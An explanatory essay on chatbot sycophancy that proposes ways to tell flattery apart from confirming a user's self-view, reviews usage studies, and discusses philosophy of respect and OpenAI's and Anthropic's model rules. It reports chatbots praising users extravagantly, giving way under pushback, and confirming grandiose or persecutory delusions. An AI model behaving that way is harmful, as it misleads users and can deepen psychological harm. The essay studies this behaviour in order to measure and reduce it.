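If a self-view is as reliable as one story, this simplifies to 1/(n + 1). An honest chatbot would give the self-view a weight of a half after one story, a fifth after four and a tenth after nine. A chatbot that merely defers to users would give it roughly the same weight regardless of the number of stories. Repeating the test with more stories from each user would show whether b falls as it should.

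Asking about the quality of the story itself is simpler, because the chatbot can read the whole story. If the chatbot's estimate of the story's quality is typically off by one point, and an estimate based on the user's self-view is typically off by three, the formula gives the self-view a weight of only 0.1. A b of 0.5 would then be hard to defend as a reasonable use of evidence.

Another check is to have someone else report the self-view. A teacher could submit the same story and write that the student who wrote it thinks they are a poor writer. The student's opinion is equally informative about the story, but the chatbot is no longer replying to the student. If b is 0.5 when the student asks and 0.1 when the teacher asks, the extra 0.4 is probably deference to the user. Chatbots may be blunter about people who are absent, but that would mainly lower all the ratings, which affects a, not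 b.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I really think I can do this job", where the user's self-view is almost the only evidence. They suggest that a model could ask about the user's qualifications instead of affirming the belief, but note that asking for evidence every time would make conversations tiresome. The regression can't show whether agreement is warranted here, because there is no q to compare it with. Showing that would require including a CV and a job description that recruiters had already assessed.

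### When self-criticism asks for comfort

Someone who writes "I'm such a bad writer" may be hoping to hear the opposite. A chatbot that responds with a generous rating might be following this implied request rather than ignoring the user's self-view. So b could be low even in a chatbot that readily defers to users' beliefs.

Researchers could separate deference to users' self-views from responses to requests for comfort by varying the self-view and the request independently. Some users would say only that they think they are poor writers. Others would add that they feel discouraged and need encouragement, and a third group would add that they already know this and only want to decide whether to enter a competition. Confident users would make the same additions. If the chatbot gives discouraged users higher ratings whatever their self-views, it is responding to the request for comfort. If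 ratings still vary with self-view among users who make the same kind of request, it is also deferring to what users believe about themselves.

Asking the model what it assumes about the user could help explain the result, but this should be done in a separate conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that models could give more sycophantic replies after being made to state their assumptions, so asking in the same conversation might create the behaviour the researcher wants to measure.

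Having every user ask for an honest rating would give a useful comparison, but it would remove some of the flattery that ordinary users receive. It also wouldn't show whether a chatbot that gave honest ratings on request would do so without being asked.

### Tone, verdicts and AI judges

A numerical rating is easy to analyse but leaves out much of what a user reads. A chatbot could rate a story 6 and praise the writer's rare gift, or rate it 6 and agree that fiction isn't the writer's strength. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found 1,658 replies (19% of the total) whose verdicts passed but which still scored at least 3.0 for sycophancy, so a test that recorded only the verdict would have missed them.

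One solution is to collect written feedback and numerical ratings in separate conversations, and fit the equation to each set. Human readers can estimate the rating that the written feedback implies, without seeing how the user described themselves. They should score comments on the story separately from comments on the writer.

Using an AI judge would be cheaper. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure. Random mistakes would only make b less precise. Mistakes that depend on the user's self-view are more serious. After "I'm a terrible writer", the judge may rate the same feedback as kinder than it would after a boast, which would lower b even if the chatbot had treated both users identically. Hiding the user's message helps, but replies such as "you're too hard on yourself" can still reveal the user's self-view,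 so human readers should check a sample from each group of users.

Noise in the human ratings lowers c. If 20% of the variation in the readers' average ratings is noise, even a perfectly accurate chatbot will have a c of about 0.8 instead of 1. The noise shouldn't distort b if every story appears equally often with each self-view. Having more readers rate each story would reduce the noise, and the researcher could correct c for what remained.

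Chatbots may also use the scale differently from people. If a chatbot gives any competent story a 7, whoever wrote it, a rating one point above the readers' average may reflect general leniency rather than flattery. To measure the difference, researchers can have the chatbot rate the same stories again, presented as the work of a stranger who isn't present. In the example of the story of quality 6, if the chatbot rated it 8 as the user's work and 7 as the stranger's, one of the two extra points would be general leniency.

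Researchers should also run the test in the chat apps people use, because results from the programming interfaces they normally test may not hold there. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares the apps with these interfaces and argues that companies often design apps to be warm and supportive.

### From stories to quarrels

The same test could cover moral judgements. ELEPHANT's paired stories tell a conflict from each side, with one party whom the forum cleared and another who was presumably at fault, but the benchmark doesn't separately vary whether the party asking feels guilty. A researcher could do this by ending each story with either "I think I behaved badly" or "I don't think I did anything wrong", then asking the chatbot how much the user was to blame. A chatbot that flatters would clear every user, one that confirms users' self-image would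 agree with the closing sentence, and an accurate one would judge by the events.

In a quarrel, however, the user's opinion is harder to dismiss, because the user was there and the chatbot has only their account. Someone who says they behaved badly may be leaving out the worst part, so an honest judge could blame them more than the story alone would justify. A high b would be clearer evidence of self-confirmation in the test with short stories, because there the chatbot can read everything it has to judge.

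## What people do and report in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer people's preferences from the messages they send to chatbots, the replies they reward and what they say about chatbots afterwards. This evidence concerns matters people care about deeply, such as their marriages and their sanity. But it seldom includes users' opinions of themselves before the chatbot replied, the information researchers most need to tell whether users wanted flattery or confirmation of their self-image.

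### Asking Claude for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, the researchers found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They used an automated classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back when necessary, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

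Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%, followed by relationships, at 25%. People asked about relationships so often that the topic accounted for about a third of sycophantic conversations. In these, Claude typically agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

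Both habits favour the user, but we can't tell from them which motive they satisfy. A reply saying that a colleague fancies the user would confirm the self-view of someone who thinks they are attractive. For someone who thinks nobody could want them, it would be a delightful surprise that contradicts their self-view.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, for example by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The extra pushback can explain only a little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, although Anthropic suggests it as a partial explanation. If pushback doubles the rate from 9% to 18%, increasing its frequency from 15% to 21% adds only about half a percentage point.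 The classifier also counted giving way under pressure as sycophancy, and Claude can only do that when a user applies pressure.

Pushback could still help separate the motives, because it shows which replies people reject. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user was insisting that the texts were fine, in which case Claude gave in to a wish for approval, or that they were clingy, in which case it gave in to the user's self-criticism. Given the same conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished the texts, which it said weren't clingy, from the anxious thoughts the user had described throughout.

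Another user wanted approval of their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them extravagantly, while Claude Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge. The request looks like a wish for praise, though someone already sure of their brilliance might ask the same thing.

Ratings from real users are also hard to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. But users who leave ratings may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a reply flattered them or confirmed their self-image.

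### Delusions of grandeur

When a chatbot agrees with a user who claims to be a prophet, it both praises them and confirms their self-view. Sharma and colleagues found a group of such conversations in a sample of 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. Users said they were prophets, divine beings or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". Such conversations are rare. Claude showed severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of the sample, and that figure also covers beliefs about other people and future events.

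*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer people in much more detail. It covered 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had been psychologically harmed by their conversations with chatbots, according to the users or their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The researchers labeled the messages with a Gemini model, which matched the majority human judgment on 78% of the 560 labels they checked by hand.

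The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea the user had just described could become "multibillion-dollar IP". The paper's headline figure for sycophancy is over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another, but it includes summaries of what the user had just said. A chatbot can summarize a belief without endorsing it, so 37.5% is a better guide to how often the chatbots praised these users.

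The chatbots added to what users already thought of themselves. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot restated a user's idea, extended it and called the user unique. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. The reply was probably more flattering than the user's own view. Once the user had accepted it, a similar reply would have confirmed what they now believed.

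This could make a self-view grow step by step. Suppose someone rates the importance of their ideas at 5 out of 10 and most enjoys hearing a rating one point higher. If the chatbot says 6 and they believe it, they will next want to hear 7. Someone who wanted only confirmation would be happiest hearing 5. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs about reality escalated.

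However, beliefs about persecution escalated too, and a taste for praise explains those poorly. Some users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right. People who think they are being stalked may badly want someone to believe them, which looks like a wish for confirmation without praise. Yet these users also asked "am I crazy?", and by agreeing that the stalkers were real, Claude reassured them that they were sane.

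*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and other people who knew the user. Of the 102 accounts that clearly described delusions, 58 included grandiose beliefs and 35 beliefs about persecution. Chatbots validated the user's beliefs in 50 of the 102.

These studies can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether praise contributes to them. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they couldn't compare these users with similar ones who received the same praise without harm. Conversations tended to last longer after a message attributing grand significance to the user, but the most absorbed users may also have prompted the most grandiose replies.

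### Complaints about unearned praise

Many people dislike flattery from chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dating from July to December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, read the results for recurring themes and paraphrased the quotations to protect the writers.

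An estimated 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, and about 10% expressed positive ones. The estimate relies on counting emotional words, so it is rough even for this forum. People who don't notice or mind flattery would also have had little reason to post.

Users who complain about unearned praise may have reasons other than self-verification, which would mean rejecting a compliment because it exceeds their self-view. One user screamed inwardly whenever ChatGPT called a technical question "Beautiful" before answering it. Someone with a very high opinion of their own questions might find this just as irritating, because it delays the answer. Another user complained that ChatGPT told them they were correct whenever they objected, although they knew they weren't always right. That user seems to have wanted a reliable second opinion, which is closer to self-assessment.

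Some users tested whether the praise was reliable. One start-up founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT approved of them all. The founder knew the ideas were bad, so the test showed that the praise was worthless, but it did not show how the founder saw themselves.

Another user welcomed ChatGPT's praise, which convinced them that their project would succeed. When they learned that ChatGPT tended to please everyone, they stopped believing the praise, lost all motivation and gave up. If they had disliked praise because it contradicted their self-view, they should have resisted it from the beginning. Their account fits Gregg's argument better, since they enjoyed the praise as long as they found it credible.

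Noshin and colleagues report that the users who valued affirmation included some with low self-esteem and others dealing with trauma or isolation. This seems to contradict self-verification theory, which predicts that people with low self-esteem will distrust praise. But some of these users said ChatGPT had helped them recognise abuse or cope with a crisis, so they may have valued having their experiences taken seriously more than compliments.

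The form of the praise may also matter. A user who worked in mental health defended GPT-4o because it told people that reaching this point was remarkable, or that seeking support had taken courage, rather than just calling them wonderful. Laboratory studies have found that people with low self-esteem accept compliments more easily when they think of them as being about specific behaviour. Someone who believes they are a coward can accept that they did one brave thing without changing that belief.

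### Asking for criticism

About 8% of the Reddit discussions concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Users told it to challenge faulty reasoning, or asked what they were overlooking and what prejudices they had. Most of these requests look more like self-assessment than attempts by people who think badly of themselves to get ChatGPT to agree. People who wanted that agreement would probably ask about the faults they were surest of, while a question about blind spots is about something the user doesn't yet know.

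It is harder to find clear cases of people seeking harsh criticism because it matches their low opinion of themselves. Noshin and colleagues mention a user who told ChatGPT they were irrational, unstable and hostile. ChatGPT accepted the description, but the user was apparently testing it by pretending to be someone else. People who do seek such criticism from chatbots may not consider the preference worth discussing, and a search for words related to flattery would probably miss them.

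Some safety researchers worry about this possibility. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) examines conversations about eating disorders. Its scoring guide rates agreement with a user's distorted view of themselves as high-risk and lists sycophantic agreement as one form of it. The guide does not show how often users want such agreement.

People with mental health problems are a good group in which to look for a wish to have one's self-image confirmed, because many of them have negative self-views. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had such problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. Of 15 chatbot behaviours, participants rejected sycophancy most firmly, and 74% said they had experienced it. Those who had experienced more of it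 tended to report worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.39).

They also rated the importance of seven qualities in a reply on a five-point scale. Honesty came first, at 4.46, and emotional warmth last, at 3.99. But the honesty question was about the AI's own uncertainty and limitations, so the score is weaker evidence that people want hard truths than it sounds. Respectful pushback, which is more relevant, scored 4.21, only slightly more than warmth. People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices, as the controlled comparisons of chatbots showed.

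The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. This may be ordinary consideration for a tired friend, but some people believe they are a burden to everyone, and talking to a chatbot lets them act on that negative self-view. A friend who was glad to help would give them evidence against the belief, which a chatbot can't do, however kind its replies, because helping is no burden to it. A chatbot could therefore leave the negative self-view in place without ever agreeing with it.

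### Companions and role-play

People who use chatbots as companions often say the chatbot affirms who they are. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 of them, recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. One said they had become more confident but couldn't tell whether this came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through their psychological problems.

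That answer is unusually candid, and it points to a weakness of all such interviews. The interviewees had used companions for between four months and five years, so they were explaining how a habit had developed over that time. In Swann's 1992 experiment, people described their thoughts while choosing an evaluator, and psychologists still disagree about what those comments reveal. Explanations given months or years later are even less certain, and people may prefer to say that a companion understands them rather than that it flatters them.

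Some interviewees still seemed to find their self-image confirmed. One said that describing their feelings about identity and ethics to the chatbot had given them a greater sense of "this is how I identify", which suggests that their self-view became firmer rather than more positive. Another called their companion "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist, because they could talk to it for hours without filtering what they said. An accurate mirror could appeal to someone who wants their self-image confirmed or to someone who wants to learn what they are like.

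Role-play provides clearer cases, because people often correct a character about things that are neither flattering nor insulting. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They developed their categories by hand and used GPT-4o-mini to apply them to all the posts. About 3% of the posts were about how characters referred to the user's identity.

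One user had to edit an AI character's messages every time it called them "she". Another wrote in their persona, the description of themselves that characters work from, that they were a human being with blood and bones, because characters had been calling them an AI. A wish to be seen correctly probably explains this effort better than a wish for praise, since the right pronoun isn't a compliment. But role-players also correct characters who get the plot wrong, and some play people unlike themselves, so these two users may only have wanted to keep the story consistent.

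In other posts, users tried out identities they were unsure of. One user who had been questioning their gender asked characters to use "he" and "him" for them. They said it felt amazing and helped them realise they were trans. The characters confirmed what the user asked them to, but the user didn't yet have a settled self-view. This is closer to an experiment, in which the user learned from their own reaction.

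The posts also describe a user whose negative self-view was confirmed when they hadn't wanted it to be. They were acting out a story in which an unfaithful partner tried to make amends, but the character told them that they "just weren't enough". The user realised that they were crying, and thought the scene had exposed their problems with self-esteem. This matches the laboratory finding that criticism hurts people who agree with it, but it doesn't show that those people seek criticism, because this user had asked for a story about an apology.

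### Putting words in people's mouths

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people can object to a kinder account of themselves. It examines cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique for replacing harsh thoughts with more constructive ones. In summer 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account more positively, still in the first person, so that "I failed" might become "I am learning". Participants answered questions before and after reading the new version, then edited it and discussed it in an interview.

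| What participants rated | Scale | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 61% fell |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 | 32% rose, 29% fell |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 | 75% fell |
| How well the text fitted who they were | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 68% fell |
| How well it fitted who they wanted to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 54% rose |
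| How far the text felt like their own | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 79% fell |

The results resemble those of Swann's 1987 experiment, in which unconfident students felt better after praise but thought it less accurate than criticism. Here, too, most people felt less bad after reading a kinder description that they found less true. But everyone read a positive rewrite, so some of the improvement in mood may have come from writing about the problem or from time passing. The text would also have felt less like their own even if GPT-4o had rewritten it without making it kinder.

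In the interviews, one participant said that the rewrite was too positive and was "making my dark side seem even darker". They already knew what they ought to do but felt unable or unwilling to do it, so the cheerful version reminded them how far they fell short. Another objected to a sentence that committed them to embracing their unique identity, because they didn't feel confident enough to say it. Self-verification theory predicts both reactions, since each person was resisting a description more positive than their self-view.

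Other objections had less to do with praise. A participant who had described her worry in detail complained that the rewrite had smoothed away the "jagged parts" and left a happy ending. She wanted an accurate account of her experience, which does not imply that she had a low opinion of herself. Several people disliked the style.

The rewrites' use of "I" may have caused much of the trouble. One participant said the rewrite was "putting words in my mouth", but would be open to suggestions from another voice. Another thought that encouragement such as "You've come this far" would be easier to accept than the same idea phrased with "I". Self-verification theory is about how other people see us, so it predicts that people will also resist unfamiliar praise from someone else. If changing "I" to "you" is enough to make the praise welcome, these participants were mainly objecting to a chatbot speaking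 for them.

Yang and colleagues use self-verification theory to explain a more positive reaction, in which participants saw the rewrite as a mirror of their own thoughts. One was moved that GPT-4o had written "often", because the word captured how they felt and a flat statement would have been too absolute. This is good evidence that accuracy can make people feel understood. Another felt both understood and complimented by the rewrite, and took it as proof that "my thoughts are not stupid" and that they were quite normal.

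One participant wanted more praise. Visa problems were keeping him from visiting his family, and he dismissed the rewrite's suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected as "empty talk". It made him feel inadequate because he couldn't take the steps it called for. He would have preferred to hear that he had already done very well and tried his best. His complaint was about optimism over what he could do next, so a chatbot that responded by becoming less positive about everything would also have withheld the approval he wanted for what he had already done.

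## Telling confirmation apart from respect for a person's self-understanding

It is decent for a chatbot to believe a user who says they are grieving, but believing a user who claims to be the greatest physicist alive doesn't help them. The chatbot would be agreeing with the user's view of themselves in both cases, so agreement alone can't show whether it treats users with respect or just defers to them. Philosophers have written a good deal about what respect requires beyond agreement, though mostly without considering machines.

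### Esteem and standing

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that people call respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), philosophers widely regard this as the fundamental distinction between kinds of respect, though some find it inadequate. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding what to do, and letting that fact limit how one treats them. The fact may be that they are a judge, that they have feelings, or simply that they are a person. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for their merits, so people can earn more of it, or lose it by behaving badly. For example, a court can owe a murderer a fair hearing without thinking well of him.

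Flattery is a false show of appraisal respect, which is a form of esteem. A compliment shows this esteem only if the speaker would not have given it to someone who deserved it less. Darwall limits appraisal respect to people's character and conduct, so "you were brave to apologise" is a clearer example than "you write well". But praise for ability also loses its value when everyone gets it.

Confirming someone's self-image can be mistaken for recognition respect. Telling a person "You know yourself better than anyone" seems to acknowledge their standing. But recognition respect requires giving their opinion proper weight, which depends on what the opinion is about. A doctor who believes a patient's report of pain is respecting the patient. If the doctor also accepts the patient's own diagnosis without an examination, that shows no further respect and is probably neglect.

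Some philosophers argue that it can be more respectful to judge someone's conduct harshly than to treat them as if they weren't responsible for it. A chatbot that tells every guilty user they did nothing wrong treats them rather like children. This doesn't make harshness respectful in itself, since the judgement still has to be fair.

Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, prefers a different distinction, between hierarchical and egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical kind is older and more basic, and that the egalitarian kind came mainly from the Enlightenment, especially from Kant. Equals can tell each other they are wrong, so a chatbot that gives way on everything is showing something like hierarchical respect, as a courtier does to a king.

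### What people know best about themselves

People have a special standing when they talk about their own minds, which philosophers call first-person authority. If someone says they are bored, asking for proof would normally be odd. They can still be wrong, because people misread their own moods and deceive themselves about their motives, but a stranger rarely has better evidence.

Commitments differ from feelings. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often settle what they believe or intend by making up their minds, not by observing themselves. Someone who says "I'm going to leave him" may be announcing a decision. If so, a chatbot that replied "statistically, you probably won't" might be right, but it would be treating the decision as a prediction.

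People have less authority about their abilities. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire checked people's ratings of themselves, and their friends' ratings of them, against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. People were better than their friends at judging traits such as their own anxiety, but their friends were better at judging their intelligence and creativity. Vazire argues that anxiety is hard to see from outside, while intelligence matters so much to self-esteem that people judge their own poorly.

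People have the least authority about how others see them. They often have a fair idea of the general impression they make, but they are much worse at telling which particular people like them. "Everyone at work thinks I'm dull" is a claim about what other people think, and the chatbot has no access to their thoughts either.

This authority also has a moral side. The philosopher Talia Bettcher argued in a 2009 article on trans identities that it is wrong to declare someone else's attitudes on their behalf, even with good evidence about them. On this view, a chatbot could guess correctly that a user is jealous and still overstep by stating it as fact.

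Most things people say about themselves mix several of these kinds of claim, so a respectful reply has to treat the parts differently.

**"I am grieving"** is mainly a report of a feeling, and a chatbot has almost no grounds to dispute it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief or self-image, the model moves towards it, and the reply gives up some honesty, independent reasoning or needed correction as a result. Accepting the feeling doesn't meet that definition, and neither does warmth alone. But the chatbot can accept the feeling without accepting every belief behind it. A man who grieves because a hoax message said his brother was dead really is grieving, and he urgently needs to hear that the message may be false.

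**"I am a Catholic"** is partly a commitment, which only the speaker can make, and partly a claim to belong to an institution with its own rules. The Church admits members through baptism or formal reception, so someone can be devoted to Catholicism without yet being a member. If a user who has said this asks whether they may take communion, a chatbot can explain the rules accurately without judging whether they are a real Catholic. If they reject some of the Church's teaching, it can say what the teaching is without commenting further.

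Someone who says "I am autistic" may be reporting a diagnosis, drawing their own conclusion from years of experience, or trying out an idea they read about last week. They have good authority about their experience, such as finding supermarket lighting unbearable, but less about whether autism explains it, because the diagnosis has public criteria and other conditions can look similar. A chatbot has no reason to quiz someone who mentions their autism while asking for help with a cover letter. But if the person asks whether they are autistic, a conversation can't establish enough to support either "that definitely sounds like autism" or "you don't seem autistic to me". An honest reply would explain what an assessment looks at and which parts of their account point toward or away from autism.

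**"I am a bad mother"** is the hardest of the five. The speaker knows that she feels guilty and usually knows what happened. She is also entitled to her own standards, which may be stricter than other people's. But she may be wrong about how much her child has suffered, and the verdict may not follow from her own standards. One test is whether she would call a friend a bad mother for doing the same thing. If she wouldn't, the chatbot can use her own values to disagree with her verdict.

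Someone who says "I am a genius" is comparing themselves with other people, and their own opinion is poor evidence for the claim. Respecting them means taking their work seriously enough to check it. If they have a proof, a chatbot can go through it and point out any line that fails, which is more respectful than calling the proof historic or refusing to look at it.

### Taylor and Leuenberger on identity

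Letting people define themselves however they like would not be enough for a chatbot to avoid these difficulties. In his essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, and sometimes by struggling against what others want to see in them. He adds that if the people around someone show them a demeaning picture of themselves, they may come to accept it, so refusing recognition can do harm.

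This gives some support to affirming chatbots, especially for people whose families or colleagues refuse to see them as they are. But Taylor also argues, using the worth of other cultures as his example, that nobody can supply a favourable judgement on demand. We may owe an unfamiliar culture the presumption that it has something valuable to offer, and the effort of studying it properly, but we condescend to it if we call it excellent because someone insisted that we should. The argument seems to carry over to individuals. A chatbot's user deserves an attentive reading of their story, but a verdict of brilliance decided before that reading is worthless even if it happens to be true.

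Taylor was drawing on an older tradition in which recognition must be mutual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fichte held that people become conscious of their own freedom only when another free being calls on them to act, and Hegel developed this idea into an account of a struggle for recognition. If they were right, a chatbot that can't demand anything for itself may be unable to recognise anyone.

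The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger applies a similar idea to AI companions in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of her article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. People come to think of themselves as funny when others laugh at their jokes, and an AI companion's responses can shape their self-image in the same way. Leuenberger thinks this has some benefits. Companions let people reflect on themselves, much as a diary does, and try out identities they would be embarrassed to show anyone else. An agreeable companion may also make them more confident.

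Her main worry is that companions are bad at correcting mistakes. They know only what the user tells them, and can't watch the user at work or ask a friend for a second opinion. People can learn that they are unkind only if unkindness has consequences, but companions rarely react to cruelty with anger or withdrawal, so a user who bullies one may conclude that the behaviour is fine. This problem differs from excessive praise because the companion misleads the user by tolerating too much.

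Leuenberger says agreeableness can make people's self-image more positive and can also reinforce their existing point of view. These effects conflict for people who think badly of themselves, and she doesn't discuss in her summary which would be stronger. One of her remedies, letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is, has the same problem. Someone convinced of their own worthlessness could turn agreeableness down to get more criticism, or leave it high so that the companion accepts their self-criticism, and neither setting would make the companion's judgements more accurate.

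### Rogers and acceptance without approval

Carl Rogers's idea of unconditional positive regard, which some experiments on AI companions draw on, offers a way to affirm people without rating them. In a 1957 paper, he argued that for a client to change, the therapist must accept the client without conditions, including feelings the client is ashamed of, and try to understand how things look from the client's side. A therapist can accept a client's rage at their father without approving of hitting him.

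Rogers also required the therapist to be genuine in the relationship, which he called congruence. People who cite him in favour of supportive chatbots can easily forget this requirement. A therapist who privately thought a client's plan was disastrous but kept calling it wonderful would not meet it, however warm they sounded.

A chatbot following Rogers might tell the guilty mother, "You feel you've let her down, and that's painful." As with the reply that only acknowledges the writer's doubts, she might hear this as agreement. A therapist has months to correct that impression. Users also often ask chatbots for the kind of verdict that Rogers preferred to leave to the client. If someone needs to know by Friday whether their story is good enough to submit, a reply that only reflects their anxiety doesn't help much.

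The philosopher Martin Buber argued in a public conversation with Rogers in 1957 that accepting people as they are is only a beginning. He thought that confirming someone also means seeing what they could become, which may require helping them in a struggle against themselves. Rogers thought that full acceptance was what let people change. Buber's "confirmation" is almost the opposite of self-confirmation as psychologists measure it, because it may contradict what the person currently believes. It is also more dangerous coming from a chatbot, which would have to decide what the person could become.

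### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on these matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public guide to how its models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" that told the model not to change its stance just to agree with a user, and to be a "firm sounding board" for people's work, not "a sponge that doles out praise". The *Model Spec* also forbade white lies to make someone feel better. If a user who had cheated on his girlfriend asked whether she would ever forgive him, the model was not to assure him that she would.

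OpenAI's rule covers both praise and agreement, but in one of its examples only the praise is labelled sycophantic. A user shares a definition of the US electoral college and says they feel it is "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects a reply that calls the definition great, labelling it sycophantic. It also rejects a reply that switches to the user's low opinion, but labels that one only "not constructive", even though it is the reply that agrees with the user. Several tests of social sycophancy similarly track praise.

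Another example concerns a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The poem ignores the usual syllable pattern, and OpenAI rejects a reply that praises it without saying so. The approved reply mentions the pattern but also calls the poem "unique and evocative", which a panel of poets might consider flattery too.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version is organised around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against the opposite failure,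 a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI says the model should raise things the user may have missed, such as how they will feel tomorrow about an angry email, without treating its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), uses it directly in training, including to rank Claude's replies. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or be sycophantic, and should meet a standard of honesty that excludes white lies. It should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also care about their long-term wellbeing. Relying on Claude is acceptable where the person would endorse that reliance on reflection.

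OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery, and both use what a person would think on reflection as a guide to what serves that person. Mowshowitz thinks they differ mainly in method, with OpenAI laying down rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also differ in how far users can switch off truthfulness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that users can change, but only with an explicit instruction, so that hints don't gradually change the model's standards. If someone asks for five minutes of shameless praise before an interview, providing it hardly deceives them. Anthropic's honesty rules are stricter, but they cover only sincere assertions, so Claude could probably grant the same request.

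Requests for insults are harder to judge. OpenAI thinks a model should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun. Most people who ask for this want a joke, but someone with a lasting contempt for themselves could ask in the same words and believe every insult. OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between the two. Complying respects the user's choice, but the model would need to know more about the person to tell whether they wanted a joke.

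These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models' actual behavior may differ. OpenAI calls its Spec a target and says its models don't yet fully meet it.

### Three possible marks of respect

The philosophers and the companies suggest that a respectful chatbot reply would change if the evidence did, take the person's reasons into account, and be able to disagree with the person without replacing their account of themselves with its own.

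Responsiveness to evidence is the easiest to test. Suppose two women each tell a chatbot "I'm a bad mother" but describe very different events.

| What she says happened | Chatbot that flatters | Chatbot that confirms | Chatbot that judges by events |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forgot her son's costume for the school play | "You're a wonderful mother." | "You're right, you failed him." | "He was probably upset, but a forgotten costume doesn't make you a bad mother." |
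| She left her son, aged four, alone overnight | "You're a wonderful mother." | "You're right, you failed him." | "That put him in real danger. Is someone with him now?" |

Only the last chatbot's answer depends on what happened. But this test has two limits. Respect must involve more than responding to evidence, because a smoke alarm does that without respecting anybody. The test also works only where there is evidence besides the person's word. For example, if someone stops saying that they are grieving, a respectful chatbot and a deferential one will both stop offering condolences.

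Paying attention to a person's reasons goes further, because it addresses how they reached their view. One woman might think she is a bad mother because she shouted at her daughter, and another because her mother-in-law disapproves of women who work. The same reassurance can't answer both. The first may need to hear about apologising to a child, while the second may want to consider whether she shares her mother-in-law's standards.

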